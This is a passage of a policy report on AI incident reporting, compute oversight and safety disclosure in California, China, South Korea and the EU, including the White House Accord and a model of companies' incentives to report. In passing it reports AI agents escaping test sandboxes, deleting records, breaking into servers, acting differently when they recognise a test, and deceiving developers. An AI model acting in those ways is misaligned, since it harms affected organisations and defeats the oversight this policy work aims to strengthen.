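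A tester who can't get public compute can rent private compute, but the Economic Security Project objects that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market. Google also develops frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in companies that do. A tester who wants to publish unwelcome results about one of these models may prefer not to rent machines from the company that owns it or invested in its developer. This is a good reason for public ownership, but it matters little for ordinary tests, because the tester could usually rent from another provider.

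### Access, staff and security

Even with all 8,000 chips, a testing laboratory couldn't examine a model that its developer refused to share. SB 53 gives outside researchers no right to a model's weights or to an unreleased model. It requires large developers to publish their approach to using third-party assessors and, when they release a model, to disclose how much those assessors were involved, but developers still choose which assessors get access.

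Suppose the developer in the earlier example announces that it has fixed the agent that deleted a clinic's appointments. If the developer sells the agent, UC researchers could build an imitation of the clinic's booking server and run the agent against it 1,000 times. If the developer used the agent only internally, the researchers would have no access to it. They might not even know what to imitate, because it is doubtful whether Cal OES could share its confidential incident reports with a university laboratory.

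Unlike California's researchers, the EU's AI Office can insist on evaluating a model. It could rent the machines for an evaluation for a tiny fraction of CalCompute's cost. A right of access is far more useful than a public cluster for checking developers' claims.

Skilled staff are also scarcer than chips. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year, the same money would pay for more than 20 of the 1,000-task tests. Someone has to design the tasks, notice when an agent behaves differently because it recognizes a test, and read enough transcripts to understand why the agent failed. SB 53 requires CalCompute to have staff who support and train its users, but investigating an AI agent is a different job from, for example, helping a biologist run a program.

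Security would be a problem even if developers wanted to cooperate. An academic cluster serves many people at many institutions, any of whom could lose a password. A developer would be reckless to put a frontier model's weights on the same machines, so CalCompute would need a separate, closely guarded section for them. The tests are also dangerous, because an agent could escape from a university's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did from theirs. If the agent injured someone, the model's developer, not UC, would have to report it, but the developer might not know it had happened.

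The consortium could address some of this in its framework, which must recommend how to choose users. Reserving 1% of an 8,000-chip cluster for independent safety tests would provide 80 chips, or about 700,000 chip-hours a year, enough for roughly 125 of the 1,000-task tests or eight comparisons of training methods. Those chips could be in the guarded section, with no internet connection, and the testers could share a small permanent staff. The legislature would have to grant the right of access to models in a separate law, which it could pass before the state buys any chips.

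## Incident duties and state planning of compute in China and South Korea

China plans public computing on a national scale and requires serious cyber incidents to be reported within hours. But the reports concern damaged networks, not AI models, and the published compute plans are about industry. South Korea's AI Basic Act has set safety duties for models above a compute threshold since January 2026, but its rule for prompt incident reports was still a draft in August.

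### China's reports within hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents that took effect on November 1, 2025. The measures apply to all network operators in China, domestic or foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

An operator that learns of an incident must first grade it, in rising order of severity, as "general", "relatively large", "major" or "particularly major". An incident is relatively large if, for example, it involves the personal information of more than 1 million citizens. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists leaks of 100 million people's information and disruption of transport or utilities for more than 10 million people under what appears to be the top grade.

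Lawyers disagree on whether operators must report incidents of the lowest grade. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* treats the duty as covering every incident. But Section 4 of CBL Translations' unofficial translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires reports only for the upper three grades, which makes the narrower reading more convincing.

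| Who reports | First recipient | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | Cybersecurity authority and police | 1 hour |
| Central government agencies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| All other network operators | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

For incidents in the top two grades, the recipients of a report should pass it to the national regulator within half an hour if it concerns critical infrastructure and within an hour otherwise. The regulator would therefore learn of a major incident at an ordinary company no more than five hours after the company did, whereas New York allows 72 hours for the company's report alone.

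The report must cover the damage so far, how the incident may develop, its probable causes and any leads on the attacker. California requires none of this beyond a short description. An operator that can't yet explain the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis, including who was responsible, is due within 30 days after the incident is resolved.

Operators face heavier penalties if a late or false report leads to significant harm. An operator that took proper precautions and reported on time may get a reduced penalty or none, so operators have some reason to report candidly.

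### Whether an AI agent's misbehavior counts

The measures define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The definition doesn't mention AI, but the causes can include cyberattacks, human actions and, in DLA Piper's (2025) wording, "software/hardware defects or failures". An AI agent that breaks into a server could therefore cause a reportable incident, whether officials regard it as an attacker or as faulty software.

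If an AI agent enters a hospital group's server in Chengdu and copies the records of 2 million patients, the hospital group must report this within four hours, or within one hour if the server is critical infrastructure. The group might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The agent's developer would have to report damage of the same grade to its own network, but the rules don't clearly require it to report what its agent did to another organization's network.

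One clause requires operators to oblige their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to notify them of incidents. If the hospital had hired the developer to maintain its servers with AI agents, the developer would plausibly have to tell the hospital what went wrong.

The dialysis clinic in the earlier example would probably have nothing to report, because a week of deleted appointments is much less serious than the published examples. The measures cover some of the damage that misbehaving AI can do, but not the misbehavior itself. An agent that deceives its developer, or gets online during a test without touching anything, harms no network.

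### AI rules and emergency plans

China also has rules and guidance written for AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, review the main documents, which differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Legal force | What it adds on incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Providers must report illegal content that they find |
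| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Plan for government | Lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| Basic security standard for generative AI (April 2025) | Recommended | Calls for ways to respond quickly to emergencies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated September 2025) | Non-binding | Names loss of control as a risk to prevent |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Guidance | Sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels |

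The Interim Measures contain the clearest reporting duty specific to AI, but it concerns the content a model generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. The measures also exclude AI that a company hasn't offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer whose unreleased research model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, would have no duty under these measures to report the escape.

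The emergency response guidelines come closer to what an AI authority would need. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and cover both attacks that use AI and tampering with models. They divide a provider's work into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. A company that followed them would notice incidents sooner, but the guidelines don't require it to report an agent's misbehavior to anyone.

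China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to include AI. The new clause supports computing infrastructure and calls for stronger risk monitoring, but it states a principle without imposing direct duties on companies, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. Newer documents deal with particular uses of AI, such as the rules on human-like chat services and the "implementation opinions" on agents listed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Chinese agencies generally use opinions to set policy, not to create duties they can enforce with fines.

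Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to tests for dangerous abilities and to the precautions they will take if a model exceeds a set threshold. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. These commitments would help officials only if they also received the test results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results.

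The state can learn some of this by testing released models itself. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often they gave non-professionals complete attack code.

### Computing power as industrial policy

Chinese authorities have planned computing infrastructure in far more detail than AI incident reporting. Under the East Data, West Computing program, central agencies had approved eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters by February 2022. Demand for computing is highest in the crowded east, while land and renewable power are more plentiful in western regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. Backups, much model training and other work where some delay is acceptable can move west, while services that require immediate responses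 stay closer to their users.

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a national target of more than 300 exaFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it suited to AI. (One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second.) A national total is nearly useless for finding large training runs because it doesn't show how the computing power is distributed. A single center with all 300 exaFLOPS could perform 10^26 operations in four days at full speed, but if the same total were split evenly among 300 centers, each would need more than three years.

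Officials could learn more from platforms that register and schedule computing capacity. In May 2025 the ministry published a plan to connect public computing resources across the country by 2028. Standard identifiers would let a platform list machines that belong to different owners and send jobs to them. To match a job with spare machines, the platform needs data on how many chips are free, where they are and how long the customer wants them. Officials could use this data to check what developers declare, as they could with a cloud provider's bills.

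There is no public evidence that Chinese authorities use these records for AI safety, though officials might consult them privately. The published aims are to use machines and electricity more efficiently and to make computing cheaper. Even then, the records could miss a company that trains in its own data center, because it may not use a scheduling platform, and a list of available capacity doesn't show whether a job trained a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

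China also has no published compute threshold that officials could use to decide which jobs to look for. Its generative AI rules require registration and a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, regardless of how much compute their models took. The World Internet Conference's report, written mainly at Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and rejects a fixed compute figure.

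### South Korea's threshold and its three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and ten times the EU's. The number comes from the act's enforcement decree. Under Article 32, the safety duties apply only if a model meets all of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total
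- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

A company responsible for such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also run a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* explains that legislators had in mind the possibility of a highly advanced AI escaping control.

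The submission isn't an incident report. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), details of what companies would have to send were still pending in January. An earlier draft notice set a deadline of three months after confirmation, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. On that schedule, the ministry could learn how a developer manages its agents, but it would not learn of an agent's attack on a hospital the day it happened.

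It is also unclear whether the duties apply to anyone. The ministry estimates that the whole act covers about 1,800 Korean companies, but SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported shortly before the act took effect that virtually no model in Korea or abroad met the standard for the safety duties. Outsiders can't easily check this, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. But 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so even if the claim was true in January, it probably won't stay true for long.

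ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the threshold as blunt and the act's reporting duties as too focused on process. The additional conditions make the threshold less blunt, since a very large but harmless model needn't qualify. They also give a developer more ways to argue that its model isn't covered.

### The draft rule on incident reports

In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a notice that would create the missing incident report. According to comments by BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The company would then have to describe its initial response within 7 days of that first report, and the cause, the scale of harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

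If the clinic's developer learned at 10 a.m. on March 2 that its agent had harmed a patient, the first report would be due by 10 a.m. on March 3. If the developer took the full 24 hours, the other two reports would be due by March 10 and March 18. On March 16, California might still not have received its first report.

The draft defines an incident as a malfunction or similar cause actually infringing someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harming public safety, which excludes near misses. Fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy and property, so an agent that copied private data could cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified on that ground, though the draft doesn't specify how serious an infringement must be.

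BSA argues that companies would report trivial errors, or assess fewer risks so that they had less to report. It wants the ministry to limit reportable incidents to death, serious injury and major property damage. This narrower definition would be clearer, but it would exclude the privacy cases and bring the Korean rule close to California's, which did not cover the breaches of 2026.

BSA also wants the deadline to start only once a company confirms an incident, but a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly. BSA's objection to the 15-day deadline is stronger, because finding the cause can take much longer, as Anthropic's revised account of its own breaches shows. The ministry could keep the 24-hour notice and allow more time for the final analysis.

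The draft counts all training-related computation toward the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets companies exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. Suppose a Korean company buys a model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 0.05 × 10^26, bringing the total to the threshold. If the ministry considered the change substantial, the Korean company would take on every duty, including for risks from training it never saw, while the original developer, which did 95% of the computation, would have none. BSA reasonably proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks it adds.

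BSA asked the ministry to wait for a working group on the act, which began in March, to finish its review. The group is expected to consider whether compute is still the right test. Until the notice or something like it takes effect, a company above the threshold must have a system for handling incidents but has no fixed deadline for reporting them to the government.

### Enforcement against developers abroad

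South Korea can fine a company at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and only after the company disobeys a corrective order, as 민, 곽 and 조 (2026) explain in *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*. California, by comparison, can seek up to $1 million for one violation.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, so ordinary fines can't begin before late January 2027. It refused to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025). Until the grace period ends, officials will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of human rights (ZDNet Korea, *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*, 2026). They would probably not investigate or fine a company over an escaped agent that hurt nobody.

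Many of the developers that could meet the threshold are foreign. The act requires some of them to appoint a representative in Korea, such as those that had at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in revenue the previous year or average at least a million Korean users a day, according to the International Trade Administration, a US agency. The ministry would then know whom to ask about a model, but it would have little to check the answer against, because the records of a training run in Texas belong to a company there and no US agency routinely collects them.

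## Reports to the state compared with developer self-disclosure

If a ministry in Seoul wants to know about a model trained in Texas, it will probably start with the developer's website. There it can read the developer's safety policy, some of its test results, and perhaps a post about something that went wrong. Self-disclosure needs no new agency and can be faster than an incident report, but the developer decides most of what to include.

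### What developers publish

A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the precautions it promises to take if a model has them. A system card, usually published on the day a model is released, describes that model's tests and their results. An incident post explains a particular failure, as Anthropic's did for its three breaches in July 2026. In the clinic example, the framework might include a promise that a person reviews every monitoring alert, the system card might give the share of tests in which the agent ignored its instructions, and an incident post might explain how the agent deleted the appointments.

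California's SB 53 makes some developer self-disclosure compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. The act lists subjects the framework must cover, such as the security of model weights, but the developer only has to describe its own approach to each, so it chooses the tests and decides which results would count as dangerous. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

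A developer can also change a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A decent argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any promise that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a voluntary framework is best read as a statement of what the company currently intends.

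SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Critics can then compare the two versions, but California can penalize the developer only for breaking the version in force at the time.

Developers also share some information privately through a channel run by the Frontier Model Forum. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training); threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can warn its competitors without revealing it to attackers. The Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, and in its slides it advises governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

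That advice is sound up to a point. If a warning from another developer about a security flaw in shared sandbox software were enough to start a company's 15-day reporting period, the company's lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings. But if the law exempted everything that companies tell each other, they could discuss a real breach among themselves and keep it from the state. A law could avoid both problems by exempting the warning but not any incident that the recipient then finds in its own systems.

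### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
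- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors

Unlike some laws, the Accord clearly covers training as well as released products, so it would apply to an agent that escaped from a test. But its reports go to the company's own board, and none of its four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public about an incident. If the auditor found that nobody had opened 60 of the 200 monitoring alerts in its sample, the board would learn of it but a regulator might not. Illinois's law would at least require the company to publish a redacted version of the audit.

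Companies also face no penalty for breaking the Accord, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The six companies could hire auditors who test different things, so a reader couldn't tell from the results which company was safest.

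CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the signatories agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. They are to form internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. Auditors could therefore start work a month before a company has settled the standards it is supposed to meet.

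Outside experts mostly doubted that the Accord would achieve much. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His colleague Shri Narayanan, however, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

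The companies were already taking or had already committed to some of the promised steps. The Accord could still matter if lawmakers use it as a draft for legislation, since it says it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" over time. Until the steps become law, a signatory can drop a commitment, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### The regimes side by side

| | Self-disclosure | White House Accord | Incident reports to California | Incident reports to the EU |
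| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Developer's choice | No incident trigger | Critical safety incident, usually with death or injury | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Speed | No deadline | No deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Detail | Developer's choice | Not specified | Four short items | Chain of events, then root cause |
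| Audience | Everyone | Company's board | Cal OES; anonymized annual summary | AI Office and some national authorities |
| Verification | Outside critics, usually without the logs | Auditor chosen by the company | No power under SB 53 to demand evidence | AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
| Investigation | Developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Internal team and auditor | None required | Developer; the AI Office may appoint experts |
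| Penalty | None for silence | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Shared learning | Anyone can use what the developer publishes | Regular meetings on standards | Annual summary | No duty to warn other developers |

OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to Cal OES, SB 53 wouldn't have let the office share it with Anthropic, and Anthropic would have had less reason to search quickly.

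Public posts can also contain far more detail than a legal form requires. OpenAI published a timeline, messages between agents and a description of how the agents got in. Engineers elsewhere can use that material to check their own sandboxes. Outsiders can also hold a company to what it has published. When Anthropic revised its account of its breaches, anyone could compare the two versions.

Self-disclosure was quick in both of these cases, well within California's 15-day deadline, but it took much longer after the Medicare and Gemini breaches. A legal deadline matters most for companies that would otherwise be slow, and CNA reported in November that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after the event, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

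The EU's clearest advantage is in verification. Readers of a public post can point out contradictions, but they usually can't see the logs, which the AI Office can demand. California's confidential reports get neither public criticism nor an inspection by officials. If the office that receives a report is short of staff, the report could sit unread and nobody outside would know.

A public post still can't replace a report to the state, because the public can judge only the incidents that someone has revealed and can't count those that developers kept quiet about.

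### When a company has reason to report

Whether a company reports an incident depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. In a simple model, it reports when:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found out

The burden of reporting includes staff time, lost customers, and the risk that a regulator or a victim uses the report against the company. The chance of discovery is the probability that someone else reveals the incident if the company stays silent. The penalty for being found out includes any fine, along with the lawsuits and loss of trust that follow when people learn that the company hid something.

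Take a developer that must report an incident in California. The figures are invented. It expects reporting to cost $3 million:

- $0.2 million for staff and lawyers
- $1 million in government penalties for the incident itself
- $0.8 million in compensation to victims
- $1 million in lost business

The maximum fine for not reporting is $1 million, while reporting would cost the company $3 million. If the fine were the only penalty, the company would stay quiet even if it were certain to be caught. Suppose exposure would also cost it $15 million in lawsuits and lost trust, for a total of $16 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of not reporting is $1.6 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting. The company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 19%.

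| Change to the rules | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Reports? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3 million | 10% × $16 million = $1.6 million | No |
| Safe harbor from government penalties | $2 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Confidential reports | $2 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Safe harbor and confidential reports | $1 million | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | $3 million | 26% × $16 million = $4.2 million | Yes |
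| Maximum fine of $600 million | $3 million | 10% × $615 million = $61.5 million | Yes |

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish a company for what it reports. Here it isn't enough alone, because it removes the $1 million in government penalties but not the compensation to victims. Agencies can't normally waive other people's right to sue. A safe harbor may also force an agency to leave a careless company unpunished. It could reasonably exclude deliberate violations and cases in which someone was hurt.

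A company that reports a flaw to the state confidentially doesn't lose business over it. But confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking the report or learning from it, so a state that offers confidentiality needs staff who can do both. The state could also keep the report secret for only a year, or only until the company has fixed the flaw, without greatly weakening the incentive to report.

Whistleblower protection changes the other side of the inequality by making discovery more likely. Suppose 20 employees know about the incident, and protection raises each one's chance of speaking out from almost nothing to 1%. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Outsiders have a 90% chance of missing the incident too, so it stays hidden with a probability of 0.82 × 0.9, or about 74%. Because small individual chances add up when many people know,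 whistleblower protection is one of the cheaper ways to get companies to report.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection and a different kind of safe harbor, which would protect outside evaluators who test a developer's model in good faith. The developer would gain nothing from it directly, but it would know that more people were looking for problems, which again raises the chance of discovery.

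The last row uses the EU's maximum fine for a company with about $20 billion in turnover. Few regulators impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would bring the expected cost of silence to $7.5 million. A fine applies only if the law covers the incident, however. California would have imposed no fine for keeping quiet about the Hugging Face attack, because the attack fell below the state's threshold.

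### What the model explains and misses

The model fits OpenAI's conduct in July fairly well. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. The model fits Anthropic's conduct less well, because the company promptly disclosed breaches that the victims it could reach hadn't noticed. Anthropic may have feared that someone would find the breaches later, valued a reputation for candor, or thought disclosure was right. A company with such motives is more willing to report than its financial interests alone would suggest, but a law shouldn't rely on every company having them.

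A more serious flaw is that the model covers only incidents the developer knows about. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its logs contain an undiscovered breach. Searching them costs $0.1 million, and reporting a breach would cost $3 million. If the developer would report any breach it found, the expected cost of searching is 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = $0.7 million. If it doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that someone else finds any breach. The developer could then honestly claim ignorance, which might limit the damage to $5 million, so not searching costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = $0.1 million on average. A larger fine for concealing incidents wouldn't reduce the incentive not to search, because a developer can't conceal what it doesn't know, but a duty to search or a lower cost of reporting would.

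The US federal government has tried to influence both sides of the inequality. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for disclosure may have made silence look riskier, but it specified no penalty, so companies couldn't tell how much riskier it was.

In November the Force advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. An unnamed official said that agencies' standards for deciding when to act after cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

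This resembles the safe harbor that GovAI suggested piloting, and a 12-month trial is a sensible way to find out whether reports increase. But the trial may be too short to reassure a company's lawyers. An investigation can easily last more than a year, and a company that reports in month 11 needs to know that it will still be protected after the trial ends. Federal agencies also can't stop a state from suing, as California's case against OpenAI illustrates.

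### Pilots and banks

Aviation has the best-known system based on keeping the burden of reporting low. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes their names and publishes lessons from the reports. It has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 a year recently.

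The FAA had started its own program in 1975, but crews were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA cannot punish pilots. The FAA also promises not to use the reports for enforcement, and it waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

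Radar may record a pilot who strays into restricted airspace, so the mistake could be discovered. Filing a report takes a few minutes and could save the pilot's license, so the pilot has more to gain than to lose by reporting. Given these incentives, it isn't surprising that so many people report.

An AI version would have to work differently because there are too few frontier developers to keep a reporting company anonymous, whereas NASA's pilots report from a pool of hundreds of thousands. A system for individual employees would be closer to the original. An engineer who had seen an agent get online without permission could tell a neutral body without waiting for the company's lawyers. The frontier developers together employ thousands of people, so an employee would be harder to identify than a company, though a manager might still recognize the incident.

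The number of aviation reports also doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, since people choose whether to file. For the worst events, reporting is mandatory. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and the board can investigate it independently.

The American banks that Egan and Heim describe, by contrast, had a legal duty to report large cash transactions, but they largely ignored it for 13 years, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Filling in the form took little effort, so the burden of reporting can't explain why banks didn't do it. They evidently didn't expect to be punished. The fine was small for a large bank, but it made the threat of punishment believable, and reports rose sharply.

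Bank customers got around the reporting rule by splitting their deposits, and AI developers could get around one by interpreting its terms narrowly. If the law covers only "significant" uninstructed actions, a company may start to classify very few of its agents' actions as significant. An authority can detect this only if audits or employees reveal some of the incidents that companies decided not to report.

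The two cases support different parts of the model. Pilots report in large numbers when reporting protects them, and banks neglected even an easy duty while nobody enforced it. Neither case proves that AI developers would behave the same way, since they are fewer and much richer than pilots and compete over secrets that banks don't have. But the cases do suggest protecting people who volunteer reports of near misses and setting credible penalties for companies that hide serious incidents.

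### Disclosure and incident reporting in 24 countries

A World Internet Conference assessment published in November 2026 gives some idea of how many countries have a working system of either kind. Researchers examined 24 countries (13 high-income, 8 upper-middle-income and 3 poorer). They asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the law requires reports of AI incidents, and answered them from public documents available by August 31, 2026. Records of official action had to date from 2024 or later.

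The researchers grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades for each indicator: S, A, B, C or D. They didn't add up points. To get an A for incident reporting, a country needed all three of these:

- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- published official records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents

Only 6 of the 24 countries got an S or an A for incident reporting, compared with 10 for information disclosure and transparency. Those incident reporting grades require published evidence of handling a case, so at least six countries in the sample have published it. Others may have too, but they would miss the top two grades if they had no official channel or legal duty.

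The two results aren't quite comparable. To get an A for disclosure, a country needed a legal duty to disclose or label AI, official guidance or supervision, and some practice by domestic companies or other organizations, such as transparency reports or safety commitments. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated images could satisfy the legal requirement, so the ten countries don't necessarily make frontier developers publish their safety tests. Developers' own publications also helped their country's disclosure grade, while for incident reporting a government had to handle a case and publish a record of it.

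The assessment counted only rules specific to AI, so China's general duty to report cybersecurity incidents did not count. State laws could count toward a national grade. EU law counted for France, Germany and Italy, so all three had a legal duty to report, and their grades depended on the other two conditions.

A "no" meant only that the researchers had found no evidence, which is a particular problem for confidential reporting systems. An office that had handled 50 reports privately could get the same grade as one that had never received any. Some contributors to the assessment work for AI developers, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. But the grading criteria are public, and the researchers recorded a source for each judgment, so others can in principle check the results.

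Sharing information across borders was nearly as rare as incident reporting. Only 7 of the 24 countries got one of the top two grades for it, which required taking part in a multinational exercise involving AI and having either an information-sharing agreement or a joint warning. Few governments have practiced telling each other about attacks by AI agents, even though an agent in a California data center can attack a clinic in Lyon within seconds.

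California's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, could become an official record of the kind the researchers looked for, but only if it describes at least one specific incident instead of just giving a total.
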